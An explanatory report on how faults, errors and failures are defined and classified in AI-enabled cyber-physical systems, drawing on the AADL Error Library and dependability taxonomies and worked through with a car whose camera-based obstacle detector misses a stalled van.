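# How faults are classified and modelled in cyber-physical systems that use AI

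## Faults, errors and failures in a system that senses, computes and acts

A cyber-physical system uses computers to measure something in the physical world, work out a response and carry it out through motors, valves, brakes or other actuators. Examples include cars that brake by themselves, drones, robots, smart medical devices and power grids. NIST's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) defines such systems as combining computation, communication, sensing and actuation to perform "time-sensitive functions". Timing matters more here than in most software because a braking command that arrives a second late may be useless. The system also works in a closed loop, changing the quantities it measures, so each new measurement includes the effect of the last action.

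*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of nearly two decades of research on the resilience of such systems, describes the loop with three equations. The physical state at the next step is xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where x might be a car's position and speed, u is the command to the actuators and w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The sensors produce a measurement yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ), where v is noise. The controller does not have access to x itself, so it computes uₖ = π(x̂ₖ, rₖ) from a goal r and an estimate x̂ of the state. Much of what can go wrong in these systems involves a difference between x and x̂.

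In an AI-enabled cyber-physical system, at least one function that affects physical behaviour is learned from data. Engineers normally characterise a function by a finite set of requirements and test it against them. *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* (Hugues and Cancila, 2022) points out that a learned function mostly has no such set. Its training data define it, and developers check it with simulations and tests that they know to be incomplete. Nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, for example, so the correct output for a given image has to come from somewhere else, usually a person who labels the image or a second sensor. Hugues and Cancila add that a human operator can no longer act as the last safeguard when the system moves faster than a person can follow. Their position paper argues from scenarios, without measurements, but its point about requirements is hard to dispute.

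### A car, a camera and an obstacle

The running example is a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its camera sends a frame every 50 ms to a neural network that detects obstacles. The frames travel over a bus, a communication line that several components share. The detector passes a list of obstacles and their positions to a tracker, which combines detections from successive frames into objects with a position and a speed. A planner uses the tracked objects to decide whether to brake, and a brake controller turns that decision into pressure at the wheels.

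At 20 m/s, the car travels one metre per frame, so if its information about a stationary obstacle is three frames old, the car is three metres closer to the obstacle than that information indicates. If the brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s², a round figure for a dry road, it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. If the detector normally reports a van stalled in the lane from 60 m away, the car can travel another 35 m before it must brake, which takes 35 frames, or 1.75 seconds.

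### From mud to hazard

Now a lorry throws mud onto the camera lens. The mud is the fault, the root cause of what follows. It is an ordinary fault. Mud splashes, dust and road debris gradually cover parts of a real camera's view, so *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a dataset of artificially degraded driving images, includes simulated dirt at three levels of severity.

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) goes through a vehicle camera part by part and records how each possible failure affects the camera's output. Some causes, such as water in the camera body, lead to "no image", while a dirty lens, such as one with mud on it, leads to "altered image". With a dirty lens, frames still arrive every 50 ms in the right format and size, so a program that checks only whether the camera is running will not detect the problem.

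The altered pixels are an error, which is a difference between a computed, observed or measured value or condition and the correct one. Here the correct values are those a clean lens would have given. A second error occurs when the detector processes the frame and outputs an empty list instead of "van, 60 m ahead".

Many errors never cause a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the source of much of this vocabulary, distinguishes dormant faults from active ones, which have produced an error. Mud on the lens of a parked car is a dormant fault while the camera is off. According to the paper, whether an error leads to a failure depends on the system's structure and behaviour. If the mud covers only a patch of sky, no later computation needs the wrong pixels. If the detector misses the van in a single frame, a tracker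 that retains objects for a few frames without new detections will still register it. The tracker provides redundancy, and the paper notes that unintentional redundancy can have the same effect.

A failure occurs when a component or system stops performing its required function within its limits, which someone has to set. Suppose the detector must report any vehicle in the lane by the time it is 50 m away. If the list is still empty at 49 m, the detector has failed, but the car as a whole has not, since it could still stop in time. Its emergency braking fails at 25 m if the brakes are still off. If the van's image grows past the edge of the smear at 15 m and the brakes come on at once, the car hits the van at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 15), about 12.6 m/s, or roughly 45 km/h.

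The hazard in this example is the car closing on a stationary van without braking. *Architecture Fault Modeling and Analysis with the Error Model Annex, Version 2* (Feiler, Hudak and colleagues, 2016) quotes ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, the international vocabulary standard for systems and software engineering, which defines a hazard as a source of potential harm or a situation with a potential for harm. Harm may not follow, because the van may drive off or the driver may brake. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) ties risk to the probability and severity of the hazard becoming reality. It also argues that harm can come from a system that meets its specification. If the detector's specification covered only upright vehicles, an overturned lorry would create the same hazard even though the system met its written requirements.

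### How the failure travels

A problem at the lens passes through several components before it reaches the brakes. Avižienis and colleagues describe this propagation in general terms. An error inside component A spreads until it reaches the interface where A delivers its service to component B. A's service then becomes incorrect, which is a failure of A, and B receives the result as an erroneous input.

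In the car, the camera delivers a spoiled frame, and the detector returns an empty list. The tracker has no detections to join, so it holds no object. The planner keeps the speed at 20 m/s because it has no record of an obstacle, and the brake controller applies no pressure because the planner has requested none. The tracker, planner and brake controller all do what their designers intended with the inputs they get, so an engineer who tested the brake controller afterwards would find nothing wrong with it.

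The pattern is older than AI. Hugues and Cancila cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, in which a relief valve stayed open after receiving the command to close. The control panel showed the command rather than the valve's actual position, and the operators based their decisions on that display.

When a system includes a learned component, naming one root cause is often not enough. Avižienis and colleagues hold that an outside fault can harm a system only if the system already contains an internal fault that lets it in, which they call a vulnerability. Mud is an outside fault, and the vulnerability may well be that the detector's training images were all clean. This fits the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which lists two kinds of fault that can appear while a learned component is in use: operating conditions unlike those of training, and input crafted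 by an adversary. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) also counts poor training data among the faults of AI systems, along with flaws in the algorithm and in the design of the model.

A washer jet removes the mud, and training the network on soiled images addresses its vulnerability. A third remedy is to detect the dirt automatically. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, train networks to mark which regions of a camera image are dirty, so that the car could at least discount the data from those regions. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), a study of an emergency braking system with a learned detector, assumes that the camera works normally and captures the scene faithfully. This is a reasonable way to isolate the detector's own shortcomings, but it means the analysis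 does not cover a dirty lens.

### The same words with other meanings

Khlaaf warns that "failure", "error" and "fault" have no consistent meaning across standards and fields, and the dirty lens is an example. Ceccarelli and Secci list it as a failure because the lens no longer performs its function.

Two standards for road vehicles cover different parts of the example. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 deals with hazards from functional insufficiencies, where the system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) place interference from the environment under ISO 21448, outside the strict ISO 26262 sense of "fault", but still call it a fault because it corrupts the sensor's output just as a broken part would.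 ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends both standards to AI, so a safety team that works with a learned detector needs the distinction even if it disagrees with the terms.

The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 reverses the causal order of fault and error for software. A programmer makes an error, and the fault is the manifestation of that error in the code. The standard also lists the more familiar sense of "error" as a difference from the correct value, so an error can come before or after a fault. Bulusu applies both terms one step later in the causal chain. Any deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal is a fault, and the error is the resulting deviation in the estimated state.

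| Source | Fault | Error | What "fault" picks out in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | The cause of an error | The part of the system's state that may lead to a failure | The mud, and the gap in training that lets it do harm |
| ISO 26262, quoted by Possenti and colleagues | An abnormal condition that can make an element fail | A discrepancy between a value or condition and the correct one | On a strict reading, nothing: mud is an outside condition |
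| ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, quoted by Feiler and colleagues | The manifestation of an error in software, or a defect in hardware | A human mistake, or a difference from the correct value, among other senses | Arguably the gap in training, as the trace of a developer's oversight |
| Bulusu | Any deviation in a signal | A deviation in the estimated state | The altered pixels |

EMV2, a notation described by Feiler and colleagues, adds error behaviour to a model of a system's architecture. Nearly all its concepts have "error" in their names, mainly to distinguish them from similar terms in the language it extends. It still treats a fault in one component as the source of errors that spread to others. This report uses the terms in the same causal sense from here on. A fault is the root cause, whether a broken part, a design defect, a gap in training data, dirt or an attacker's interference. An error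 is a departure from the correct value or condition, and a failure is the loss of a required function.

### Reasoning about errors before anyone builds the system

An architecture model precisely describes a system's components, the connections between them, and the hardware that runs each piece of software. For the car, it would record that the camera produces a frame every 50 ms, that the frames share a bus with other messages, and that the detector and the tracker run on a particular processor. The model doesn't need to include the neural network's weights. It represents the detector as a box with inputs and outputs, and engineers annotate each input and output with what can go wrong there. Feiler and colleagues use AADL, a standard language for writing such models in a form that a computer can read and analyse.

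One reason to do this early is cost. Feiler and colleagues cite a 2002 study that found software can make up more than 75% of the cost of a safety-critical system. As much as 70% of that goes on rework to correct mistakes in the requirements or architecture that engineers found only when they put the parts together. These figures are old and at the high end, and Feiler and colleagues also revised the notation, so the figures are a better guide to the size of the problem than to the costs of any particular project.

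The kind of mistake involved is a stronger argument. Feiler and colleagues trace much of the rework to mismatched assumptions between components about units, data rates or delays. Suppose the detector team counts a frame's age from its arrival at the processor, while the planner team counts from when the shutter opened. If the frame took 100 ms to cross the bus, the planner overestimates the distance to the van by 2 m. Each component passes its own tests, and the discrepancy shows up only in a description of the whole system.

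Manual analyses also tend to stop too soon. According to Feiler and colleagues, experts usually follow the consequences of a failure mode for only one or two levels. In the dirty-lens example, two levels lead to the tracker, well short of the brakes. A program that works from an annotated model can follow every connection to the end and repeat the analysis whenever the design changes.

An analysis of the model can trace only what the engineers have entered. If nobody records that the camera may deliver an altered image on time, the analysis will not produce the empty list or the van. Probabilities are even harder to supply. Ceccarelli and Secci meant to rate the risk of each camera failure, as their method normally requires, but found no reference data for credible ratings.

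## Classifying errors by value, timing, presence and subtlety

Engineers who annotate an architecture model need a list of the ways a component's output can be wrong. The list has to be short because they go through it for every connection in the system. EMV2 includes such a list, called the Error Library. *The AADL Error Library* (Procter and Feiler, 2018) explains the reasoning behind it and defines several of its error types mathematically.

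### A message as a value and a time

The library starts from David Powell's work on the assumptions engineers make about how components fail. In Powell's model, a component provides a service, which is a stream of service items, each with a value and a delivery time. In the example of the car approaching the stalled van, the service is the tracker's messages to the planner. The tracker sends a message every 50 ms with the distance to the nearest obstacle in the lane, so one service item could be "50 m, delivered at 500 ms".

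Powell's approach defines an error as a deviation that an imaginary all-knowing observer could identify, whether or not anything inside the car could identify it too. The approach needs this observer because nobody can call an item wrong without knowing the right answer. Procter and Feiler describe the observer as having full knowledge of the system's specification. If the specification itself is wrong, the observer can judge a dangerous message to be correct.

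In 1990 Bondavalli and Simoncini classified errors as coarse if the system can detect them and subtle if only a perfect observer could. Procter and Feiler make the same distinction but use the terms "detectable" and "undetectable". They also set aside errors too small to change the system's behaviour. For example, if the tracker reports 50.02 m instead of 50 m, the planner still brakes at the same moment.

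The library also distinguishes errors by whether they affect a single item, a bounded sequence of items or the whole service. The bound on a sequence, k, depends on the system. If the planner can tolerate at most five missing messages in a row, k is 5, and a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels five metres in that time.

### Errors of presence, value and timing

Procter and Feiler describe four families of error. Service errors concern presence, meaning whether all the expected items, and no others, arrive. Value errors concern the content of items, timing errors concern when they are delivered, and replication errors concern copies of the same item. The table shows the main types of service, value and timing errors.

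| Family | Single item | Bounded sequence | Whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Item omission, item commission | Late start, early termination, transient omission; early start, late termination, transient commission | Service omission, service commission |
| Value | Detectable (out of range, out of bounds) or undetectable | Stuck value, out of order, bounded value change | Out of calibration |
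| Timing | Early delivery, late delivery | High rate, low rate, rate jitter | Early service, delayed service |

Commission is the less intuitive of the two kinds of presence error. Feiler and colleagues' guide to EMV2 gives the examples of a spurious message and of overheating warnings that continue after the engine has stopped. In the car, a commission error might be a brake command that nobody requested. A message that reads "lane clear" while the van is in the lane is a value error, because the message arrived but its content was wrong.

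In some sequence errors, each item looks fine on its own. A stuck value is one example. Suppose the tracker's program hangs and its last message, "60 m", goes out again every 50 ms. Each copy is on time and plausible, but after 35 of them the car is 25 m from the van, the last point at which it can stop, and the planner still places the van 60 m away. In an out-of-calibration error, the readings change as they should but are all wrong by roughly the same amount, say 8 m too long.

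Engineers can measure timing errors against different time references. Rate errors concern the interval between one item and the next. Feiler and colleagues give the example of a sender that transmits every 25 ms to a receiver that takes 26 ms to process each message. Each message waits 1 ms longer than the one before, so after a minute a new message waits about 2.4 seconds, unless something discards the backlog. Early and delayed service concern the time of day or the time since start-up. If every tracker message is 100 ms late, the intervals between messages are still exactly 50 ms, and a watchdog program that measures only intervals will not raise an alarm.

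### The formal definitions

In Procter and Feiler's notation, S is a service and sᵢ is one of its items. The item's actual value is vᵢ and its actual delivery time is δᵢ. Vᵢ is the set of correct values, and Dᵢ is the correct range of delivery times. The symbol ε stands for an empty item, one that was never delivered. C is the largest change engineers expect between consecutive values, and sᵢ(j) is the jth copy of an item.

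The tracker's messages are numbered from 0, when the van is 60 m away. Message i is due at 50i ms and should read 60 − i metres. The allowed error is 1 m either way, and the allowed delay is 10 ms, so message 10 should read between 49 m and 51 m and arrive between 500 ms and 510 ms. In the definitions, k is set to 5 and C to 3 m.

| Error type | Definition | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Item omission | ∃ sᵢ ∈ S : sᵢ = ε | Message 10 never arrives |
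| Transient service omission | ∃ [sᵢ … sᵢ₊ₖ₋₁] ⊂ S with sᵢ₋₁ ≠ ε and sᵢ₊ₖ ≠ ε : ∀ sⱼ ∈ [sᵢ … sᵢ₊ₖ₋₁], sⱼ = ε | Messages 10 to 14 are missing; 9 and 15 arrive |
| Service omission | ∀ sᵢ ∈ S : sᵢ = ε | The tracker sends nothing at all |
| Item value error | ∃ sᵢ ∈ S : vᵢ ∉ Vᵢ | Message 10 reads 58 m |
| Bounded value change | ∃ sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ ∈ S : abs(vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁) > C | Message 9 reads 51 m and message 10 reads 58 m |
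| Late delivery | ∃ sᵢ ∈ S : δᵢ > Dᵢ | Message 10 arrives at 600 ms |
| Symmetric value | ∃ sᵢ ∈ S : ∀ j, k ∈ [1, n], vᵢ(j) = vᵢ(k) and vᵢ(j) ∉ Vᵢ | The planner and a backup monitor both receive 58 m |

In the last row, k is merely the number of a copy and has nothing to do with the length of a sequence.

The late message shows why value and time need separate treatment. Message 10 reads 50 m, which is correct for the moment it describes, so it has no value error. A planner that treats the reading as current has the distance wrong by 2 m, just as with the frame delayed on the bus, so a timing error at the planner's input has become a value error inside the planner. The transient omission is worse because the planner receives nothing new for 300 ms between messages 9 and 15, and the car covers 6 m in that time.

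Service omission applies only when no messages arrive. If the tracker crashes after message 20, the error is instead early service termination, which is a sequence error. However, Procter and Feiler also say that a sequence error that lasts longer than k becomes a service error. The two rules are consistent only if the engineers treat the crash as the start of a new service and count from there.

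### Which errors a receiver can detect

When message 10 reads 58 m, nothing in the message shows that it is wrong, since an obstacle could well be 58 m away. If the planner has stored message 9, which read 51 m, it can tell that something is wrong, because a stalled van does not move 7 m farther away in 50 ms. Whether an error is detectable therefore depends on the receiver as much as on the error, and engineers can make more errors detectable by having the receiver store earlier messages or by giving it a second source.

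The check on changes between messages can miss errors and can also flag correct readings. If the tracker's readings fall by 0.8 m per message instead of 1 m, no step exceeds C, but after 35 messages the planner places the van 32 m away when it is at 25 m. If a car cuts in 20 m ahead, the correct distance drops from 50 m to 20 m in one step, which meets the definition of a bounded value change although both values are right. Avižienis and colleagues count such false alarms and missed losses of function as the two ways in which a detection mechanism can itself fail.

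Errors of presence and timing are usually easier to detect than wrong values. *The Customizable Fault/Error Model for Dependable Distributed Systems* (Walter and Suri, 2003) places early, late and missing messages among the errors that a single receiver can detect by itself, along with garbled bits and values outside the permitted range. The planner can detect timing and presence errors in the tracker's messages because each message is due at a known time. This would not work for an alarm that sounds only in an emergency, because a missing alarm would look the same as a drive with no emergency.

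The library has two subtypes of detectable value error for single items, "out of range" and "out of bounds". A value is out of range if it lies above or below the permitted limits, such as a distance of −4 m. Publications define "out of bounds" differently. Procter and Feiler use it for a value that the expected data type cannot represent, such as text where the planner needs a number. Feiler and colleagues use it for a state with several dimensions that lies outside what the system can control, even though each dimension is within its own range. For example, a planner might ask for 6 m/s² of braking and 6 m/s² of sideways acceleration at once on a road where the tyres can manage 8 m/s². Either is possible alone, but together they need about 8.5 m/s². *Architecture-Led Safety Process* (Feiler, Delange and colleagues, 2016) defines the term as a value outside a set that the application determines,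 such as the limits of stable control. This is close to the second meaning, and the publication takes its list of error types from the EMV2 standard, so the second meaning is the better guess for an existing model. A team that writes a new model should record which meaning it has chosen.

The guide also lists alternative names, including "benign value error" for a detectable error and "subtle value error" for an undetectable one. The word "benign" is risky because a distance of −4 m is harmless only if the planner has a range check and responds sensibly when the check fails. Undetectable errors are often trivial, as in Feiler and colleagues' example of a rounding error.

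### Comparing copies

Many systems send the same item to several receivers or compute it several times. Comparing the copies can expose an error that no receiver could detect alone. In an example from Walter and Suri, a node (one computer in a network) should send the value 50 to two others, whose range checks accept any value from 0 to 100. Because of a fault, it sends 30 to one and 70 to the other. Neither receiver can detect the error until they compare the values they received.

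The Error Library calls this an asymmetric error, in which at least one copy differs from the others. Copies can differ in value, timing or presence. For values, the library distinguishes between copies that must match exactly and copies that need only be close. Two sensors on different parts of the car will never give identical distances, so engineers have to choose a threshold, and any disagreement smaller than the threshold goes unnoticed.

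A symmetric error affects every copy of a message in the same way. If the tracker computes 58 m instead of 50 m and sends the result to both the planner and a backup monitor, their copies will match. Comparing them can reveal only errors introduced after the message was copied. To check the tracker itself, the car needs a second source, such as a radar with its own tracking software.

The second source also has to fail independently of the first. Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical channels can protect against physical faults, assuming hardware components fail independently, but not against a design fault that recurs under the same conditions, because every channel contains it. The remedy is to give each channel a separate design for the same function. Faults with a common cause tend to produce errors that the detection mechanism cannot tell apart, and the resulting failures are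 called common-mode failures.

Walter and Suri give the number of nodes a system needs to tolerate each kind of error. They assume that all nodes are connected to one another and exchange messages within a known time limit, and that up to f of them are faulty. If the faulty nodes produce only errors that every receiver can detect, f + 1 nodes are enough. If a faulty node may send the same plausible but wrong value to everyone, the system needs 2f + 1 nodes so that the correct ones can outvote the faulty ones. If it may send different plausible values to different receivers, which is called a Byzantine fault, the system needs 3f + 1 nodes and extra rounds of messages.

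For a system with a mixture of faults, Walter and Suri give the condition N ≥ f_B + 2f_S + 3f_A + 1, where N is the number of nodes and f_B, f_S and f_A are the numbers of benign (detectable), symmetric and asymmetric faults. One fault of each kind requires seven nodes. A designer who treated all three as asymmetric would need ten. A simple check can also move a fault into an easier class. For example, if a node sends each receiver a different value and all the values are out of range, the fault is asymmetric unless the system has a range check, which lets it discard the messages.

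These savings depend on the assumption about which faults will occur, and the evidence for that is weak. Walter and Suri cite only anecdotal evidence that detectable faults are the most common and asymmetric ones the rarest. Slides from DISC (2004), a conference on distributed computing, set out Powell's way of accounting for the uncertainty. If X is the assumption about faults, then

Pr(property holds in the real system) = Pr(property holds, given X) × Pr(X is true of the real system) + ε

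The second factor is the coverage of the assumption, and ε is a small remainder for cases where the assumption fails but the system copes anyway. Suppose a braking system avoids collision in 99.99% of emergencies when no asymmetric fault occurs, and no such fault occurs in 99% of emergencies. Ignoring ε, the system avoids collision in about 98.99% of all emergencies. Improving its behaviour under the assumption would add at most a hundredth of a percentage point, so effort is better spent on the assumption itself.

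### How long, how far and how regularly

Procter and Feiler describe three more properties of errors, none of which has its own family in the library. One is permanence, or whether an error lasts for a bounded time. A splash on the lens that the washer removes causes transient errors, while a crack in the lens causes permanent ones.

An error is recoverable if the receiver can correct it. A tracker that retains an object for five frames without new detections can correct for four missed frames but not for ten. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system that corrects errors without recording them may gradually use up its redundancy before anyone notices.

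Consistency is whether the errors follow some statistical distribution. A reading that is always 8 m too long is stable, and one that varies without a pattern is jittery. Avižienis and colleagues instead call failures consistent when all users perceive them identically, which the Error Library calls symmetric.

### Late and out of range

A message cannot be both early and late, but it can be late and contain an impossible value. The library represents this by making early delivery and late delivery subtypes of the same parent, item timing error. Types under one parent exclude each other, but types from separate hierarchies can occur together.

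In EMV2, such a combination is a type product, written with an asterisk. Feiler and colleagues show an output with the annotation {OutOfRange, LateDelivery, OutOfRange\*LateDelivery}, which means its messages may be out of range, late, or both. Without the third entry, the annotation would not cover a distance of −4 m that arrives at 600 ms. A type product also covers any subtypes of the types it combines. Out of range divides into above and below range, and item timing error into early and late, so the product of out of range and item timing error covers four combinations.

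Value and timing errors each have three separate hierarchies, for items, sequences and services. A value can therefore be out of range and also part of a bounded value change. All presence errors, however, share one parent, so Procter and Feiler state that no two can occur together. Their formulas do not fully support this, because a service in which every item is missing also satisfies the definition of item omission, which requires only that some item is missing. The exclusion makes more sense as a rule for labelling each error with the one name that describes it best.

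### Effects or causes

Mud on the lens, a loose camera bracket and a bug in the tracker could each make message 10 read 58 m. The Error Library gives all three the same label, because it classifies what arrives at the planner. An older tradition, associated with Jean-Claude Laprie, classifies the causes. Its fullest version, the taxonomy by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sorts faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether a fault is natural or human-made, internal or external, in hardware or in software, malicious or not, and permanent or transient. Eight two-way distinctions would allow 256 classes, of which Avižienis and colleagues consider 31 likely.

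Procter and Feiler give five reasons for preferring to classify by effects. The first, which comes from Walter and Suri, is ambiguity. A fault lasting a few seconds might count as permanent in one system and temporary in another. The mud is similarly hard to classify, because Avižienis and colleagues define natural faults as those that arise without human participation, and it is not obvious whether a lorry driver on a dirty road has participated.

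Even when faults are classified by their effects, the class of a fault still varies from system to system. Walter and Suri write that a fault that is benign in one system may be an asymmetric value fault in another, depending on the checks built into each. Procter and Feiler's claim that a focus on effects makes such ambiguity impossible is therefore too strong. The advantage of this focus is that a designer can use the variation to tell whether a given system can cope with the fault.

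Classifying errors by their effects is also more manageable, because a sensor can fail for practically endless reasons but affect the rest of the system in only a few ways. Feiler and colleagues mention overheating, radiation, low power and defective material as possible causes of sensor failure, but list only three effects on the rest of the system: a wrong reading, a missed reading or no readings at all.

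A short list of effects also lets engineers analyse a component without knowing the rest of the system, and gives them some assurance that the list is complete. An expected item either arrives or does not. If it arrives, its value is either correct or incorrect, and its timing is either within the accepted range or outside it. Items that nobody expected are commissions. These categories cover every possibility at this level, but their subtypes are not guaranteed to be complete.

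Their fourth reason concerns how components fit together. Engineers can write down what each component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. If the planner assumes distances accurate to 1 m, a value error breaks that assumption, and the planner then typically breaks its own guarantee to brake in time. The last reason is that safety and security analysts can sometimes share one model, since a false distance has the same type whether dirt or an attacker causes it.

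Classifying errors by their effects leaves out their causes, which anyone repairing the car needs to know. A dirty lens needs cleaning, a loose bracket needs tightening and a software bug needs fixing, but "item value error" describes all three equally well. Feiler and colleagues acknowledge that the receiver sees no difference between the sources of an error, but that diagnosis benefits from knowing the source. Avižienis and colleagues add that an intermittent fault does not require the system to isolate the faulty part or switch to another, so even an automatic response depends on knowing something about the fault. Causes also matter for prediction. Whether two copies of a component will produce symmetric errors depends on whether they share a design fault, and estimating the coverage of an assumption requires some idea of what causes the faults.

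In practice, the two approaches overlap. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by cause, but they classify failures by content, timing, detectability, consistency and consequences, and they describe errors by the failures that result. Apart from consequences, these failure categories are nearly the same as the Error Library's. EMV2 can also represent causes. Engineers can mark an error event as a design error or an operational one, and can define a type such as "overheated" for use inside a component, with "slow service" as its effect on other components. It seems right to model causes inside components and effects between them. The dispute is about what should travel along the connections in a model, and the case for effects there is strong.

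Procter and Feiler, who created the library, expect most security problems to show up eventually as one of the familiar error types, but leaked confidential data will not. If an eavesdropper copies the tracker's messages, each one still reaches the planner with the right value at the right time.

Concurrency, where several tasks run at once and share data, is another difficulty. The 2016 guide includes types for it, such as race conditions, in which the result depends on which task reaches the data first, and deadlock, in which tasks wait for each other forever. These types describe causes more than effects. A race may produce a wrong value, for example, and a deadlock may produce an omission. Procter and Feiler call their work on such families an experiment and say that its benefits and drawbacks are not yet clear. They have also not settled how best to describe errors that occur together.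 The options include a type product and a dedicated type, as in the replication family.

### Guidewords in other methods

The Error Library can also be used without AADL, as a set of guidewords that prompt analysts to consider each way a system might depart from its intended behaviour. In HAZOP, a brainstorming method from the British chemical industry of the 1970s, experts apply words such as "less" and "late" to the parameters of each component. In STPA, developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT, analysts apply guidewords to control actions, such as a command to brake. They ask whether a hazard would follow if the controller did not provide the action, if it did provide it, if it acted too early or too late, or if it stopped too soon or continued too long. In the safety-process report, Feiler and colleagues match the Error Library's types to these four questions, placing omissions under "not providing"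 and wrong values and most commissions under "providing". The match is imperfect. They place early termination of a service under "not providing", although a brake command that ends after half a second is a clear case of stopping too soon. STPA's question about providing an action also covers more than value errors, because a command can meet the specification and still be dangerous in the situation, such as full braking with a lorry close behind. The Error Library classifies errors in the messages themselves in more detail, with separate types for a stuck value, a drop in rate and a disagreement between copies.

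## Where the errors of learned components fit the classification

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the lane ahead of the car. In the Error Library's terms, the neural detector commits an omission error if it misses the pedestrian and a commission error if it reports an obstacle that does not exist. It commits a value error if it gives the pedestrian the wrong position or label, and a timing error if it takes too long to process the frame and delivers its list of objects late.

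Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, reaches almost the same list by asking what could endanger a vehicle. The example, published by the British standards body BSI, concerns a network that finds traffic signs. The network can miss a sign, report one that isn't there or put one in the wrong place. Hawkins writes a requirement for each error, but none sets a deadline. The network must detect a stop sign within 80 m in 95% of frames and place it within 1.2 m of its true position. The third requirement limits false detections, apparently to 1% of frames without a sign. At the running example's 20 frames per second, that would allow one false sign every five seconds on average, so a later component has to combine several frames before the car brakes.

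Whether a misplaced detection counts as a value error or an omission depends on a chosen tolerance. To score a detector, researchers match its boxes to real objects. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), a study of monitors for a detector that uses lidar (laser ranging), counts a box as a match if its centre lies within 3 m of the object's. By that rule, a pedestrian reported 2 m from the true position counts as found, but one reported 4 m away counts as missed. If the scoring also includes false detections, the misplaced box counts as one, so a single error is recorded as both an omission and a commission.

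### What counts as one item

The type of an error also depends on what the engineer treats as the service item. Suppose a detector lists only two of the three pedestrians in front of it. The error is an omission if each object is an item, but a content error if the item is the message that carries the list on the data bus, because that message arrived on time.

| What the detector does | If each object is an item | If each message is an item |
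|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian | Omission | Value error |
| Reports a ghost obstacle | Commission | Value error |
| Misplaces or mislabels a pedestrian | Value error | Value error |
| Takes 90 ms over a frame instead of 40 ms | Late delivery of every object | Late delivery |
| Crashes and sends nothing | Omission of every object present | Omission |

This affects the choice of safeguard, because a watchdog that checks for missing messages will detect the crash but not the missed pedestrian. If the architecture model uses only the label "omission", a reader may assume that the watchdog covers both. The model should therefore define the item at each connection.

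The error rate also depends on whether each object or the whole message counts as one item. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies its methods to vision-based landing, treats the whole output as wrong if it contains a single missed or false box. If a detector finds 19 of the 20 pedestrians in a frame, its error rate for that frame is 5% counted by object and 100% counted by message.

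Whether a missed detection counts as an omission also depends on which component's output is examined. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. The first eight misses are omissions at the detector's output but not at the tracker's, because the tracker still reports the car. The omission reaches the tracker's output only at the ninth miss.

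### Plausible and wrong

The detector should send the planner an empty list when the road is empty. If it sends an empty list when a pedestrian is in the lane, the message still has the right format, arrives on time and describes an ordinary situation. Yatbaz and colleagues call such a failure silent because the planner receives no indication that anything is missing.

Simple checks can catch some of the detector's errors, such as a box that lies outside the image or a pedestrian who appears to be ten metres tall. A tracker can also detect that an object it was following has disappeared, but if the detector never found a pedestrian, the tracker has no history to compare.

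Of the errors in the table, late and missing messages remain easy to detect because each message is due at a known time. Most of the others are undetectable without further information. For example, the car has no expected number of pedestrians to compare with the number it detects.

### Confidence scores

The detector also gives each box a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and discards boxes that score below a threshold. Suppose a pedestrian in poor light scores 0.4 and a life-size figure on a poster scores 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the pedestrian, which is an omission. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 corrects this but introduces a commission, because the detector now reports the figure on the poster as well as the pedestrian.

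A detector's scores are useful when it has drawn a box but the box's content is uncertain. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 m ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may allow the vision system to recognise the object. A planner that receives only a list of accepted boxes, without scores, can't take this precaution.

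A detector may output no box for an object it misses, which leaves no confidence score to examine. Yatbaz and colleagues tested how well a simple confidence measure identifies frames with missed objects. The measure treated a frame as suspect if the highest score in it was low. They used 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. In 918 of them, the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor extending 50 m ahead of the car.

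The result is given as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad frame is rated more suspect than a randomly chosen good one. The confidence measure scored 0.436, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The likely reason is that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so at least one of them usually gets a high score. This is a crude way to use confidence, and the result does not rule out better ones, such as examining the boxes just below the threshold.

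Another approach is to calibrate the scores, so that about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses a study in which recalibration improved the scores on foggy street scenes, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. It also discusses a study in which a detector tested on driving images from a different collection erred mostly by missing objects. Both studies set their thresholds using data similar to the training data, so neither can guarantee a miss rate in new conditions. Calibration also concerns only the boxes a detector produces, so a detector with perfectly calibrated scores could still miss half the pedestrians.

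### Detectors of unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input differs from the training data. The car should be more cautious when an image is unfamiliar, because the network is presumably less reliable on it.

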